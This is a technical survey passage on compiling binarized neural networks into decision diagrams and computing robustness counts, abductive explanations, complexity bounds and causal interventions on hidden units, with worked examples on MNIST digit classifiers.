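A full tree of tests would need seven nodes. The diagram needs fewer because nodes 2 and 3 can both lead to node 4, where the output depends only on B.

One can count the inputs that produce a 1 by working up from the bottom of the diagram. Half of the continuations from node 4 end in 1, so the share is 3/4 at node 2, 1/4 at node 3 and 1/2 at node 1. Four of the eight inputs therefore produce a 1.

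A similar single pass finds the distance to the nearest input with the other label. For example, the input A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 gives output 1. At each node, following the input's actual value requires no flip, and following the other value requires one. Reaching output 0 takes at least one flip from node 4, two from node 2 and one from node 3. From node 1, the minimum is two flips whether or not C is one of them, so the distance is 2.

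### How large a unit's diagram can get

After a diagram has tested some of a unit's inputs, their values matter only through how much of the threshold the remaining inputs must still supply, so two paths with the same remainder can merge. With arbitrary real weights, few paths have the same remainder. Shi and colleagues cite a general bound from earlier work of O(2^(n/2)) nodes for n inputs. For a unit with 256 inputs, 2^(n/2) is about 3 × 10³⁸.

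Integer weights produce far fewer distinct remainders. If W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold, each of the n levels has at most about 2W remainders, so the diagram has O(nW) nodes. With weights of ±1, W is at most about 2n for any unit that is not constant, so the diagram grows no faster than the square of the number of inputs. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives a construction for binary weights that uses k(n − k + 1) nodes for an "at least k of n" unit. That is four nodes for the example above and 2,550 for the previous section's unit with 100 inputs and k = 50.

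Real weights can be scaled and rounded to integers, with some loss of accuracy. Shi and colleagues tested this on single units that distinguish 0 from 1 in 256-pixel images. Two digits of precision gave 98.6% accuracy and one digit gave about 97.8%. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and with five digits all ten runs exceeded the available memory.

*Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (Tang, Hatano and Takimoto, 2023) gives a size bound that depends on the unit's margin ρ instead. The margin is the smallest distance between the weighted sum and the threshold over all inputs, divided by the total size of the weights. The diagrams have O((n²/ρ⁴) ln(1/ρ)) nodes, so they stay small when no input comes close to the threshold. The bound is more useful for real weights than for binary ones. The margin of a ±1 unit can be as small as 1/n, and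 the bound then grows faster than n⁶, while the direct construction never needs more than about n²/4 nodes.

Their algorithm also examines all 2ⁿ input combinations of a unit with n inputs, which limits it to units with few inputs. On ten small digit classifiers, it produced circuits of 1,595 to 4,963 gates, compared with 3,994 to 6,049 for the exact method of Shi and colleagues. Robustness checks took 15% to 31% less time.

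### From units to a network

Connecting the units' diagrams gives a circuit that computes the same function as the network, but the quick methods above no longer work on it because different units can depend on the same inputs. In the exclusive-or network from the first section, the output is +1 when at least one of h₁ and h₂ is −1, and each of them is −1 on a quarter of the inputs. Treating the two as independent gives 1 − (3/4)², or 7/16, as the share of inputs with output +1. The true share is 1/2, because h₁ and h₂ are never −1 together.

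Counting becomes easy again if the circuit meets two conditions. The parts that feed each and-gate must have no inputs in common, so that their shares can be multiplied, and no two inputs to an or-gate can ever be true together, so that their shares can be added. Shi and colleagues compile the network's circuit into a sentential decision diagram (SDD), which meets stricter versions of both conditions. SDDs include ordered decision diagrams as a special case and can be exponentially smaller. The compiler works through the circuit gate by gate, combining the SDDs of each gate's inputs into a new one.

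The following become cheap once the SDD exists:

- finding an input with a given output, or establishing that there is none
- counting the inputs with a given output
- computing how often a pixel is white among all inputs with a given label
- identifying pixels that never matter, or that can push the decision in only one direction

Shi and colleagues use an ordered decision diagram to calculate the distance to the nearest input with the other label. The calculation takes linear time on such a diagram.

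The difficult step is now compilation. Combining SDDs of sizes s and t can take time proportional to s × t, and compiling a network requires many such steps in sequence, so the total time can grow exponentially. A better compiler probably can't avoid this in general, because if every circuit compiled quickly into a form whose satisfiability is easy to check, every SAT problem would be easy too. Compiling even a single unit with arbitrary weights is NP-hard.

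*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) compares types of classifier by how hard it is to answer explanation queries about them directly. It considers nine queries and finds that all are tractable for decision trees and none are tractable for BNNs.

### Two digit networks with similar accuracy

Shi and colleagues compiled convolutional networks that distinguish two digits in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. A 3 × 3 filter produces 49 hidden bits, a 2 × 2 filter reduces these to nine, and one output unit takes those nine as input. The networks are unusually easy to compile because no unit has more than nine inputs, even though there are 2²⁵⁶ possible images.

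They trained two of these networks to distinguish 1 from 2, with the same design but different random starting weights:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| SDD nodes | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average flips needed to change the label, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Largest number needed for any image | 27 | 13 |
| Average flips needed, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

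Computing the average over all possible images requires compilation. The computation starts with the set of images that share one label and removes every image that a single flip would take out of the set. These are the images at distance 1. Repeating the step on the remaining images gives those at distance 2, then 3, and so on, with a count at each stage.

The two networks differ by 1.25 percentage points in accuracy and by a factor of more than three in this average. The factor overstates the practical difference because nearly all of the 2²⁵⁶ images look like random noise. Tang and colleagues likewise consider the average over all inputs of little practical use and measure robustness on samples instead. On test images the ratio is still about 1.7, and for some of them changing a single pixel changes Network 2's classification.

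The less robust network has the smaller diagram, so a compact compiled form, like fast verification, is no evidence of a good network.

### Compiling binarized networks

Shi's three co-authors had earlier compiled BNNs differently, with an algorithm that learns a diagram from examples. The algorithm builds a candidate diagram, and a SAT solver searches for an input on which the diagram and the network disagree. The algorithm uses any such input to correct the diagram, and stops when the solver proves that none is left. Learning a diagram with n nodes can take n of these solver checks and more than 6n² evaluations of single inputs.

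BDD4BNN builds the diagram directly from the weights instead. It converts each unit's count into a diagram and combines the diagrams for each layer. It then computes which hidden states the layer can reach, so the next layer's diagram only has to cover those. When it joins the layers, it eliminates the hidden bits, leaving one diagram per class that tests only input pixels.

*Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) extended the tool and compared the two methods on a network with 64 inputs, five hidden units and two classes. For all images within five flips of a smiley-face drawing, the learning algorithm took about seven hours to produce a diagram of 12,297 nodes, while the direct method took 0.09 seconds to produce one of 13,127 nodes. The sizes differ partly because the two methods treat images outside the region differently.

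The direct method also has limits, and they depend heavily on how many inputs the diagram has to cover. The networks below classify shrunken or full-size MNIST digits into ten classes:

| Pixels | Hidden units | Accuracy | Inputs covered | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 45 | 14.9% | all | 16,834 |
| 36 | 25 | 27.1% | all | 153 million |
| 64 | 10 | 49.2% | all | unfinished after 8 hours |
| 784 | 200 | 87.0% | within 3 flips of an image | 49,996 |
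| 784 | 200 | 87.0% | within 4 flips | 493,820 |
| 784 | 200 | 87.0% | within 5 flips | 5.7 million |

The first three rows come from the 2023 paper. The last three come from the 2021 paper and are averages over ten images. None of the networks the tool compiled in full is accurate enough to be useful. Shi and colleagues could compile functions of 256 pixels, probably because each of their units takes only a few bits as input, while every unit here takes the whole previous layer. For the 784-pixel network, each additional flip makes the diagram about ten times larger. Spreading the work over 39 parallel processes cut the time for the 36-pixel network from about three hours to under two minutes, but compiling the 64-pixel network remained infeasible.

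Within a small region, queries are fast once the network has been compiled. For a network with 100 input pixels and 100 hidden units, building the diagrams and counting the misclassified images within four pixel flips took an average of 707 seconds on one core, of which the counting took only 1.4 seconds. The same diagrams also show which classes the network assigns to the altered images. Another network labelled most of the misclassified neighbours of one image of a 0 as 2s.

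Exact counts also provided a check on the approximate counter of Baluta and colleagues. The 2021 paper reported that 26 of 115 approximate counts fell outside the promised margin. However, its exact counts were of departures from an image's true label, while the approximate counter counts departures from the network's own prediction. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues used the approximate counter's definition, and all 294 counts that the counter completed were within 20% of the exact number, much closer than the guarantee requires. The exact tool solved all 360 tasks, including the 66 on which the approximate counter ran out of time.

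Research on compilation has since broadened. In *On Challenges and Opportunities in the Translation of Deep Neural Networks*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange describe a proof-of-concept translation of BNNs into finite automata, machines that read an input symbol by symbol. *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers* (2023) uses compilation to calculate Shap scores, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* and *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, both from 2026, apply circuits to other classifiers.

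### Can a person read the result?

A compiled diagram is faithful to the network's function on every input it covers. *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (2025) counts ordered decision diagrams as global explanations, which explain a classifier's behavior as a whole. A faithful diagram is not necessarily intelligible, however. In *Optimizing Binary Decision Diagrams with MaxSAT for classification*, Hu, Huguet and Siala (2022) call decision diagrams inherently understandable, "especially with small sizes". They train diagrams of limited depth from data instead of compiling them from a network.

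Unlike the four-node diagram above, a diagram with thousands of nodes is unreadable. A person could follow an image through an ordered diagram one pixel at a time and reach the right label without learning why the pixels matter. Large diagrams may not summarize much either. In the 100-pixel example, the diagram for the predicted class averaged about 625,000 nodes for a region of about 4.1 million images, or fewer than seven images per node.

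The nodes don't correspond to parts of the network either. For a fixed order of inputs, two networks that compute the same function have the same reduced diagram, however different their hidden units are. Changing the order can produce a different diagram for the same network. The diagram is useful for testing claims about the function, but finding out what a hidden unit does requires going back to the network or keeping the hidden bits as variables in the diagram.

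People can understand some of the answers that a diagram makes easy to compute. Shi and colleagues found that most pixels in their network for distinguishing 0 from 1 could push the decision in only one direction. They also found that the network ignored a block of pixels near the middle of the image, because those pixels feed a single hidden unit that doesn't affect the output. Each finding can be stated in one sentence and holds for all 2²⁵⁶ images, although the diagram has 5,900 nodes.

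Zhang and colleagues extract "essential features", which are the pixel values shared by every image in a region that the network assigns to a given class. These are necessary for the prediction within that region, but an image can have all of them and still belong to another class. A set of pixel values sufficient for the prediction explains more directly why the network assigned the label, and a solver can search for one without first compiling the network.

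## Finding the inputs that guarantee a prediction

An abductive explanation of a prediction is a set of input values that guarantees the prediction, whatever the other values are, and from which no value can be removed without losing the guarantee. Let v be the input, c its predicted class and S a set of input positions. S is sufficient if the network predicts c for every x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S. It is an abductive explanation if no smaller set inside S is also sufficient. Abductive explanations are also called prime-implicant explanations or sufficient reasons, although some researchers use "sufficient reason" for any sufficient set, even one with unnecessary values.

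A set of inputs S is sufficient exactly when no change to the inputs outside S alters the prediction. Its counterpart is a contrastive explanation, a set of inputs that can alter the prediction when changed. The flip distances in the previous section are therefore the sizes of the smallest contrastive explanations.

### Deleting one input at a time

The usual algorithm needs only the network's formula and a solver:

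1. Start with all of the input's values, which trivially guarantee the prediction.
2. Remove one value, and ask the solver for an input that agrees with the remaining values but gets a different prediction.
3. If no such input exists, leave the value out for good. If the solver finds one, put the value back.
4. Do the same for each of the other values.

*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* has a small example, a BNN that separates common hollyhocks from other plants by four yes-or-no features. It answers "yes" if a plant has deciduous foliage and also has either heart-shaped leaves or both large flowers and a light green stem. Suppose a plant has all four features. Testing them in the order below gives:

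| Value to remove | Values still fixed | Is there an exception? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| foliage | leaves, flowers, stem | yes, a plant without deciduous foliage | keep |
| leaves | foliage, flowers, stem | no | drop |
| flowers | foliage, stem | yes, a plant with neither heart-shaped leaves nor large flowers | keep |
| stem | foliage, flowers | yes, a plant with neither heart-shaped leaves nor a light green stem | keep |

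The explanation is foliage, flowers and stem. If the algorithm checks the values in the reverse order, it drops the stem and the flowers and returns foliage and leaves. Both answers are abductive explanations, because neither contains an unnecessary value, but the second is shorter, so the algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the shortest explanation.

The algorithm needs only one pass over the input values. If a set of values fails to guarantee the prediction, every subset of it also fails, so a value that the algorithm has put back never becomes removable later. An input with n values takes n solver calls, or 784 for an MNIST image, but each call solves a SAT problem and can take exponential time.

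A prediction can also have an enormous number of explanations. The earlier unit outputs +1 when at least 50 of its 100 literals are true. If an input makes all of them true, any 50 of the input values form an abductive explanation, so there are about 10²⁹ of them. Reporting only one wrongly suggests that its 50 inputs matter more than the others. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a summary that avoids this problem by scoring each input by the share of all abductive explanations that contain it. Every input of this unit would score one half. Computing such scores for a whole network may require listing a very large number of explanations.

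### Three pixels that guarantee a zero

Shi and colleagues used their compiled digit networks to find the shortest explanations. Their network for distinguishing 0 from 1 was 98.74% accurate. For one correctly classified 0, the shortest explanation was three white pixels. With those three fixed, the network outputs "0" for all 2²⁵³ ways of filling in the other 253 pixels. The explanation for a 1 was two white pixels in the centre and some patches of black pixels to the left and right.

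They then filled in the free pixels of the 0 so that the image looked like a 1. The network still classified it as a 0, as the explanation guaranteed. They did the same with a 1 made to look like a 0, and report similar results for other pairs of digits.

The three-pixel explanation is faithful and short. It doesn't make the network's behavior look sensible, and it shouldn't, because the network doesn't distinguish the digits the way a person would. Someone who expected it to justify the prediction might find it baffling, but it is very informative for someone deciding whether to trust the network.

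### Spiking networks as causal models

In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) computed abductive explanations for networks that process an image over several time steps. At each step, a neuron adds the weighted signals it receives to a running total. When the total reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, outputting 1 and resetting its total to zero. Otherwise it outputs 0 and keeps the total for the next step.

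Kar and colleagues' causal model has one Boolean variable for each neuron at each time step. Each variable outside the input layer has an equation that determines whether its neuron fires, given the neurons that feed it and its own past. The model is a Boolean encoding of the network in which every equation also has a direction, from causes to effects. The definition of an abductive explanation doesn't use this direction, since it depends only on what follows from the equations. They leave actual causes, for which the direction matters, to future work.

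The experiments used twelve networks trained on MNIST, each with one hidden layer. Six had weights of 0 or 1 and distinguished the digits 1, 5 and 9, with test accuracies from 91.7% to 95.3%. The other six had weights of −1, 0 or 1 and classified all ten digits, with accuracies from 85.0% to 92.2%. Half of the twelve networks received each image as a random sequence of spikes over 4 to 16 steps, and the rest received a single black-and-white image in one step.

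They ran the deletion algorithm with a SAT encoding and with SMT (satisfiability modulo theories), which also allows arithmetic in the formulas:

| Weights and digits | Hidden neurons | Mean time, SAT | Mean time, SMT | Mean explanation length, of 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1; three digits | 8 | 11.1 hours | 3 minutes | 98 |
| 0 or 1; three digits | 16 | 5.8 hours | 8 minutes | 214 |
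| 0 or 1; three digits | 32 | 10.7 hours | 8 minutes | 164 |
| −1, 0 or 1; ten digits | 32 | – | 60 minutes | 280 |
| −1, 0 or 1; ten digits | 64 | – | 47 minutes | 432 |
| −1, 0 or 1; ten digits | 128 | – | 16 minutes | 437 |

SMT was 44 to 209 times faster on the three-digit networks, a difference due more to the encoding than to SAT solvers themselves. The SAT version of each equation refers to every set of inputs large enough to reach the threshold, while the SMT version uses the sum directly. As with robustness queries, reasoning directly on the sum helps a great deal. Izza and colleagues used a solver that works on such sums, and it took about half a second to find each abductive explanation for BNNs that distinguish two MNIST digits. The networks differ too much for a direct comparison, but explanations clearly don't have to take hours.

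The number of solver calls grows linearly with the number of input neurons. Kar and colleagues write that this guarantees that the algorithm scales, but it does not limit how long each call takes. Their own SAT runs took hours on networks with at most 32 hidden neurons.

The explanations are also long. A list of 437 pixel values, more than half of the image, is faithful but more than a person can take in. The length may come partly from explaining the exact firing pattern across all the output neurons at one time step, which is a stricter requirement than keeping the predicted digit. The BNN explanations of Izza and colleagues, which guarantee only the predicted class, averaged 19 to 30 pixels.

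### How much the SHAP comparison shows

Kar and colleagues proved that an abductive explanation never contains a pixel whose weights to the hidden layer are all zero, because such a pixel cannot affect the output and so is unnecessary in any set. They contrasted this with SHAP, a widely used tool that estimates the Shap scores from the previous section by running the network on sampled inputs. They called a pixel relevant according to SHAP if its score was above a threshold δ or below −δ, and counted how many of these pixels had no connection to the hidden layer.

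| Samples | Mean computation time | "Relevant" pixels with no connection |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 s | 57.5% |
| 100,000 | 38.3 s | 46.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 173.6 s | 37.0% |

The paper's headline figure of 47% is the average of these three rows, so it depends on the choice of sample sizes. It also depends on δ, whose value the paper doesn't report. If the tool fills in missing pixels independently, the exact score of a pixel with no connection should be zero. Its non-zero score would then be sampling error, which shrinks with more samples, and a higher δ would remove more of these pixels. The experiment shows that SHAP with a limited number of samples can give misleading results on these networks, but not that 47% is typical of SHAP or that exact scores would have the same fault.

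The error rate is also hard to judge without knowing how many pixels had no connection. If half had none, choosing pixels at random would give an error rate of about 50%. The paper doesn't report this random baseline.

The guarantee as stated excludes little. Anyone with the weights can find the disconnected pixels without a solver, by looking for inputs whose weights are all zero, and ignore whatever SHAP reports about them. But a pixel can be connected and still be irrelevant, like the block of ignored pixels that Shi and colleagues found. The check on SHAP would miss such pixels, so the true share of irrelevant ones could be higher than the table suggests. An abductive explanation excludes these too, because for every pixel in it, some input matches all the explanation's other pixels and produces a different output. This property is much stronger than having a connection, and the deletion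 algorithm ensures it without extra work.

### Checking the precision that ANCHOR reports

The tool ANCHOR explains a prediction with a rule, such as "white and male" for a prediction that someone earns more than $50,000 a year. It treats the model as a black box and reports the rule's precision, which is the share of matching inputs that get the same prediction. ANCHOR estimates precision from samples and looks for rules with a precision close to 1, while an abductive explanation has a precision of exactly 1.

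Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, used BNNs to check these estimates. They combined three formulas: the network, the rule and a description of the valid inputs. The precision is then a ratio of two counts:

precision = (valid inputs that match the rule and get the same prediction) / (valid inputs that match the rule)

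They trained a BNN with about 25 units per layer on each of three datasets, generated rules for 300 inputs from each, and estimated both counts with an approximate model counter. ANCHOR's reported precision averaged more than 0.99. The table gives the average difference between the reported precision and the precision estimated by counting, first over all combinations of feature values and then only over inputs that differ from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule.

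| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Mean difference, all combinations | Mean difference, near the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan approval | 83% | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Income above $50,000 | 82% | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Reoffending after prison | 63% | 0.25 | 0.21 |

On the income data, rules with a reported precision of 0.99 held for only about 65% of all matching combinations. The formal guarantee on the counts is too weak to establish this, because it allows each count to be off by a factor of 1.8. The result depends on the counter's errors being much smaller in practice, and earlier studies put them at around 4%.

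Counting also gives every combination of feature values the same weight, including combinations that describe nobody. ANCHOR's estimate depends on the distribution it samples from, which for tabular data normally follows the training set. A rule could therefore hold for 99% of realistic people and 65% of all combinations, and both figures would be right. The differences are smaller near the original input, which is consistent with this explanation, but they don't disappear. Someone who reads "precision 0.99" as a description of the network in general would be badly misled.

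The unrestricted check doesn't need a Boolean network. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues note that random sampling would estimate the same precision very efficiently, and sampling works on any classifier one can run. Counting becomes useful when valid inputs must satisfy conditions that random samples rarely meet.

### Shorter explanations with a weaker guarantee

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) cite studies in which sufficient or contrastive explanations helped people predict a model's behavior better than scores for each feature did. They also describe a common complaint that, when a guarantee must be absolute, a single strange exception can make the explanation include many more inputs.

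A probabilistic explanation needs to preserve the prediction for only a share T, such as 99%, of the ways to fill in the other inputs. Izza and colleagues tested this on seven BNNs, each of which distinguishes two digits in black-and-white MNIST images. At T = 0.99, the average explanation length across the networks fell from 19–30 pixels to 9–13. The average time rose from about half a second to 28–345 seconds, because every deletion requires an approximate count. For the network that distinguishes 0 from 8, 11 of 100 runs timed out.

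The deletion algorithm also loses its guarantee of minimality, because fixing another value can lower the share. For example, the unit from the first section that computes "x₁ or not x₂" outputs +1 on the input (+1, +1) and on three of the four possible inputs overall, so the share is 75% with nothing fixed. Fixing x₂ at +1 lowers it to 50%. A set that falls short of the required share may therefore contain a smaller set that reaches it. The algorithm guarantees only that no single value can be removed, and removing several at once might still work. Izza and colleagues cite earlier experiments with decision trees in which this happened in only 0.2% of cases.

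Sampling is an alternative to counting here too. Their formula requires about 18,400 samples to estimate the share within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the network is. For thresholds up to 0.97, they found that sampling gave similar results to counting and was much faster. They used counting for the BNNs because they wanted tighter guarantees at 0.99.

For images, a 99% guarantee is much weaker than a 100% guarantee. With more than 770 pixels free, almost all of the possible images look like noise, so every image that a person would recognize as a digit could fall within the 1% of exceptions. A probabilistic guarantee that weights all possible images equally may therefore provide almost no information about recognizable digits, which an absolute guarantee would cover.

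### How hard explanation queries are

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed comparing types of model by how hard it is to answer questions about their predictions. They considered decision diagrams that test each input at most once per path, single threshold units, and ordinary networks with ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

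| Question | Decision diagram | Single unit | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs alter the prediction? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set of values sufficient? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set with at most k values? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the other inputs give a "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

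NP-complete and coNP-complete problems are about as hard as SAT. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems probably remain hard even with a perfect SAT solver, because the search has two layers: finding a small set of inputs, and checking that every setting of the other inputs keeps the prediction. #P-complete problems are as hard as counting all solutions of a formula. Small explanations are easy to find for a single unit, because one can rank its inputs by how strongly they support the prediction and fix them in that order until the remaining inputs cannot reverse it.

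*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* proves that finding a single abductive explanation is NP-hard even for a binarized neural network (BNN). The proof turns any SAT formula into a BNN that outputs "yes" only on solutions of the formula, with a small addition to ensure that one known input gets a "no". The explanation of that "no" is the empty set exactly when the formula has no solution, because the network then outputs "no" on every input. A fast algorithm for finding abductive explanations of BNNs would therefore also solve SAT quickly.

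Even approximating the shortest explanation is hard in the worst case. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) studied sets of inputs that fix the output of a Boolean circuit with a given probability. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of inputs and α is any positive constant. Since no set has more than d members, this result rules out almost every useful guarantee.

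Deciding whether an input matters to a prediction can also be difficult. Under a strict test, an input matters only if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. This test would catch the connected but irrelevant pixels that the check on SHAP misses. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) shows that deciding whether an input passes this test is in Σ₂ᵖ for neural networks.

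These are worst-case results. Izza and colleagues computed explanations in half a second, which shows that trained networks can be much easier to explain than the worst case. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their measure isn't a definitive account of interpretability. It measures how much computation an explanation takes, not how easy the explanation is to read, and the shortest explanation may take the longest to compute.

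### Inputs that never occur

An absolute guarantee covers every possible combination of input values, and most combinations never occur. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) give the example of a classifier for images of 0 and 1. A set of pixels might determine the prediction for every real image of either digit, but not when the remaining pixels show part of a cat. The set then doesn't meet the definition, so the explanation has to include more pixels to rule out such images.

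One option is to restrict the guarantee to realistic inputs. Given a detector π that outputs 1 for realistic inputs, the prediction must stay the same for every way of filling in the other values that makes π output 1. For tabular data, a short formula may describe the valid inputs. Images usually need a trained detector, and Amir and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, explaining a classifier together with a detector is at least as hard as explaining the detector. Finding the smallest change that alters a decision diagram's prediction takes polynomial time without a detector, but is NP-complete when the detector is a neural network. If the classifier is also a neural network, adding the detector doesn't change the complexity class.

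The guarantee also depends on the detector's accuracy. A solver searches for any exception that the formula allows, so it will find any unrealistic images that the detector wrongly accepts and miss realistic images that the detector wrongly rejects.

Another possibility is to narrow the range of the free inputs. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) considers guarantees that hold when the free inputs stay within a distance ε of their actual values, or when they take the values of a fixed baseline input. Checking the baseline version takes one run of the network, but it covers only one alternative to the original input. The paper's approach is to train networks that provide short explanations along with their predictions.

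One can also replace the space of all inputs with a dataset. Bassan and colleagues proved that explaining a single prediction is still NP-hard in this setting, but that a global explanation can be found in polynomial time. A global explanation is one set of features whose values preserve the prediction with high probability, on average over the whole dataset. Adding a feature can never lower this average, so one can again find such a set by deleting features one at a time. The result applies to any model that one can run, including continuous networks. Its weakness for images is that fixing a modest number of pixels may leave only one matching image in the dataset, which preserves the prediction trivially.

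All of these replies make explanations more relevant to ordinary use, but they also change what is being claimed. The three-pixel explanation of a 0 is revealing because it also covers images that look like a 1. If we considered only realistic images, the same three pixels might seem a reasonable sign of a 0, because in real images they occur together with the rest of the digit. Someone worried about attacks or unfamiliar data also needs to know what the network does with unrealistic inputs.

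### The hidden units are missing

The hollyhock network has five hidden units, and each outputs +1 for exactly one of the five combinations of features that count as a hollyhock. For the plant with all four features, the active unit is the one that tests for all four. Foliage and leaves alone are still a correct abductive explanation, because if the plant had small flowers or a darker stem, another unit would switch on instead and the answer would still be "yes". No single unit tests for foliage and leaves alone, so the explanation is true of the network's function but doesn't describe how the network reached its answer for this plant. Finding that out requires intervening on the hidden units.

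## Flipping hidden units to find what caused an output

Flipping a hidden unit measures what that unit contributes to one prediction. The experimenter runs the network, reverses the unit's bit, recomputes the later layers and compares the new prediction with the original.

In the exclusive-or network, whose output is +1 if at least one hidden bit is −1, the possible flips give these outputs:

| Units flipped | Input (−1, −1), where h₁ = +1 and h₂ = +1 | Input (−1, +1), where h₁ = +1 and h₂ = −1 | Input (+1, −1), where h₁ = −1 and h₂ = +1 |
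|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| h₁ only | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| h₂ only | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| both | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The input (+1, +1) produces the same hidden bits as (−1, −1), so its results are the same. Flipping either hidden unit alone changes the output at (−1, −1), whereas only flipping h₂ changes it at (−1, +1), and flipping h₁ as well cancels that change. Flipping more units can therefore leave the output unchanged even when flipping fewer would change it.

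Gradient methods try to estimate such effects from the slope of the output, which works badly here. At (−1, −1), the output unit's sum is −2, where the sign function is flat. The slope is zero, which suggests that neither hidden unit matters, although flipping either one changes the output. The surrogate gradient of Courbariaux and colleagues is also zero here, because it passes only where the sum lies between −1 and 1. At (−1, +1) the sum is 0, and the surrogate gives both units a slope of −1, although only h₂ can change the output on its own. (The slope does correctly indicate that flipping h₁ would push the sum further above the threshold.)

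Flipping each of n units on its own takes only n runs, but testing every subset of them takes 2ⁿ, counting the original run with no flips. The 500-unit network of Narodytska and colleagues has 500 single flips, 124,750 pairs and about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ subsets in total.

Testing sets of units matters because flipping a single unit in a wide network often doesn't change the prediction. Suppose the output layer has weights of ±1 and no scaling. Flipping one bit in the last hidden layer then changes the difference between two classes' sums by 4 or not at all. If the winning class leads by 100, no set of fewer than 25 flips in that layer can change the prediction, and someone who flips its units one at a time will conclude that none of them matters. Flips in earlier layers can have wider effects, because each one changes every sum in the next layer.

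### Hidden states that no input produces

Flipping h₁ at (−1, +1) creates (−1, −1), the only hidden state that this network cannot reach. The result correctly shows how the output unit responds to that state, but not how the network behaves when it runs normally.

No input can produce most states of a wide layer. A layer of 4,096 units has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ conceivable states, but 784 black-and-white pixels can produce at most 2⁷⁸⁴ of them. To check with a solver whether any input produces a particular state, an engineer needs only the part of the formula up to that layer.

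Flipping a hidden unit can put a network in a state that no input can produce. Leblanc and Germain trained a network with five hidden units to predict house prices. One unit is on when the median income in a block of houses exceeds $65,460, and another is on when it exceeds $28,200. Switching off the $28,200 unit while the $65,460 unit stays on lowers the predicted price by $60,000, but no block can produce this state, because its median income would have to be both above $65,460 and no higher than $28,200.

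Continuous networks have the same problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) builds a small ReLU network and shifts its hidden values by the average difference between two classes. The shift changes the decision to class A, but only by activating a unit that is inactive on every natural example of class A. Moving the shifted values back into the range spanned by natural examples turns that unit off, and the decision no longer changes. An experimenter who looked only at the output would have attributed the decision to the wrong mechanism.

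One remedy is to intervene only through states the network can reach. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) changes the input so that a chosen group of units becomes less active, then records which other units change. In a hand-built network that sorts points into four quadrants, the strongest links connected each quadrant's output unit to the two units that detect the signs of its coordinates, as the design intended. Trained networks gave structures with up to 365 relations, compared with at most 23 in the hand-built ones. But untrained networks with random weights gave structures of similar size to the trained ones, so a large structure is not evidence that a network has learned anything.

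Using only hidden states that some input can produce makes it harder to isolate one unit. In the exclusive-or network, the only input that sets h₁ to −1 is (+1, −1), which also sets h₂ to +1. Changing the input from (−1, +1) to (+1, −1) leaves the output at +1 but changes both hidden bits, so the result doesn't show the effect of h₁ alone. Someone reverse-engineering the output unit needs to flip one bit with everything else fixed, because that shows how the later layers use it. Someone predicting the network's behavior should care more about changes of input, which show what could happen in an actual run.

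### Overdetermined outputs and actual causes

In the state (−1, −1), flipping either hidden bit leaves the output at +1, and flipping both changes it to −1. The output is overdetermined because either bit alone is enough to produce it. Under the "but-for" test used in law, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. By this test, neither bit caused the output, even though the two together clearly did.

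Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory of actual causes to handle such cases. It describes a situation by variables and by equations that determine each variable from others. A BNN fits this description exactly, with its units as the equations, much like the spiking networks of Kar and colleagues. In the version by Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, a set of values is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

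1. The values and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing the values would change the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

If the hidden state is (−1, −1), the two bits together are the cause of the output, and each bit is only part of a cause. Earlier versions of the theory called each bit a cause by itself, because they allowed the experimenter to set the other bit to a value it did not have. Halpern sees some merit in both answers. The newer answer distinguishes this case from one in which both bits are necessary, where each is a cause by itself.

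Overdetermination occurs in any unit whose count is well above its threshold, whether or not unreachable states are involved. Similarly, if a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to two, no single vote decides the result, but any eight of the 17 voters could reverse it by switching. If an "at least k" unit is on and m of its literals are true, its actual causes are all the sets of m − k + 1 true literals. Listing them all can be as impractical as listing every abductive explanation.

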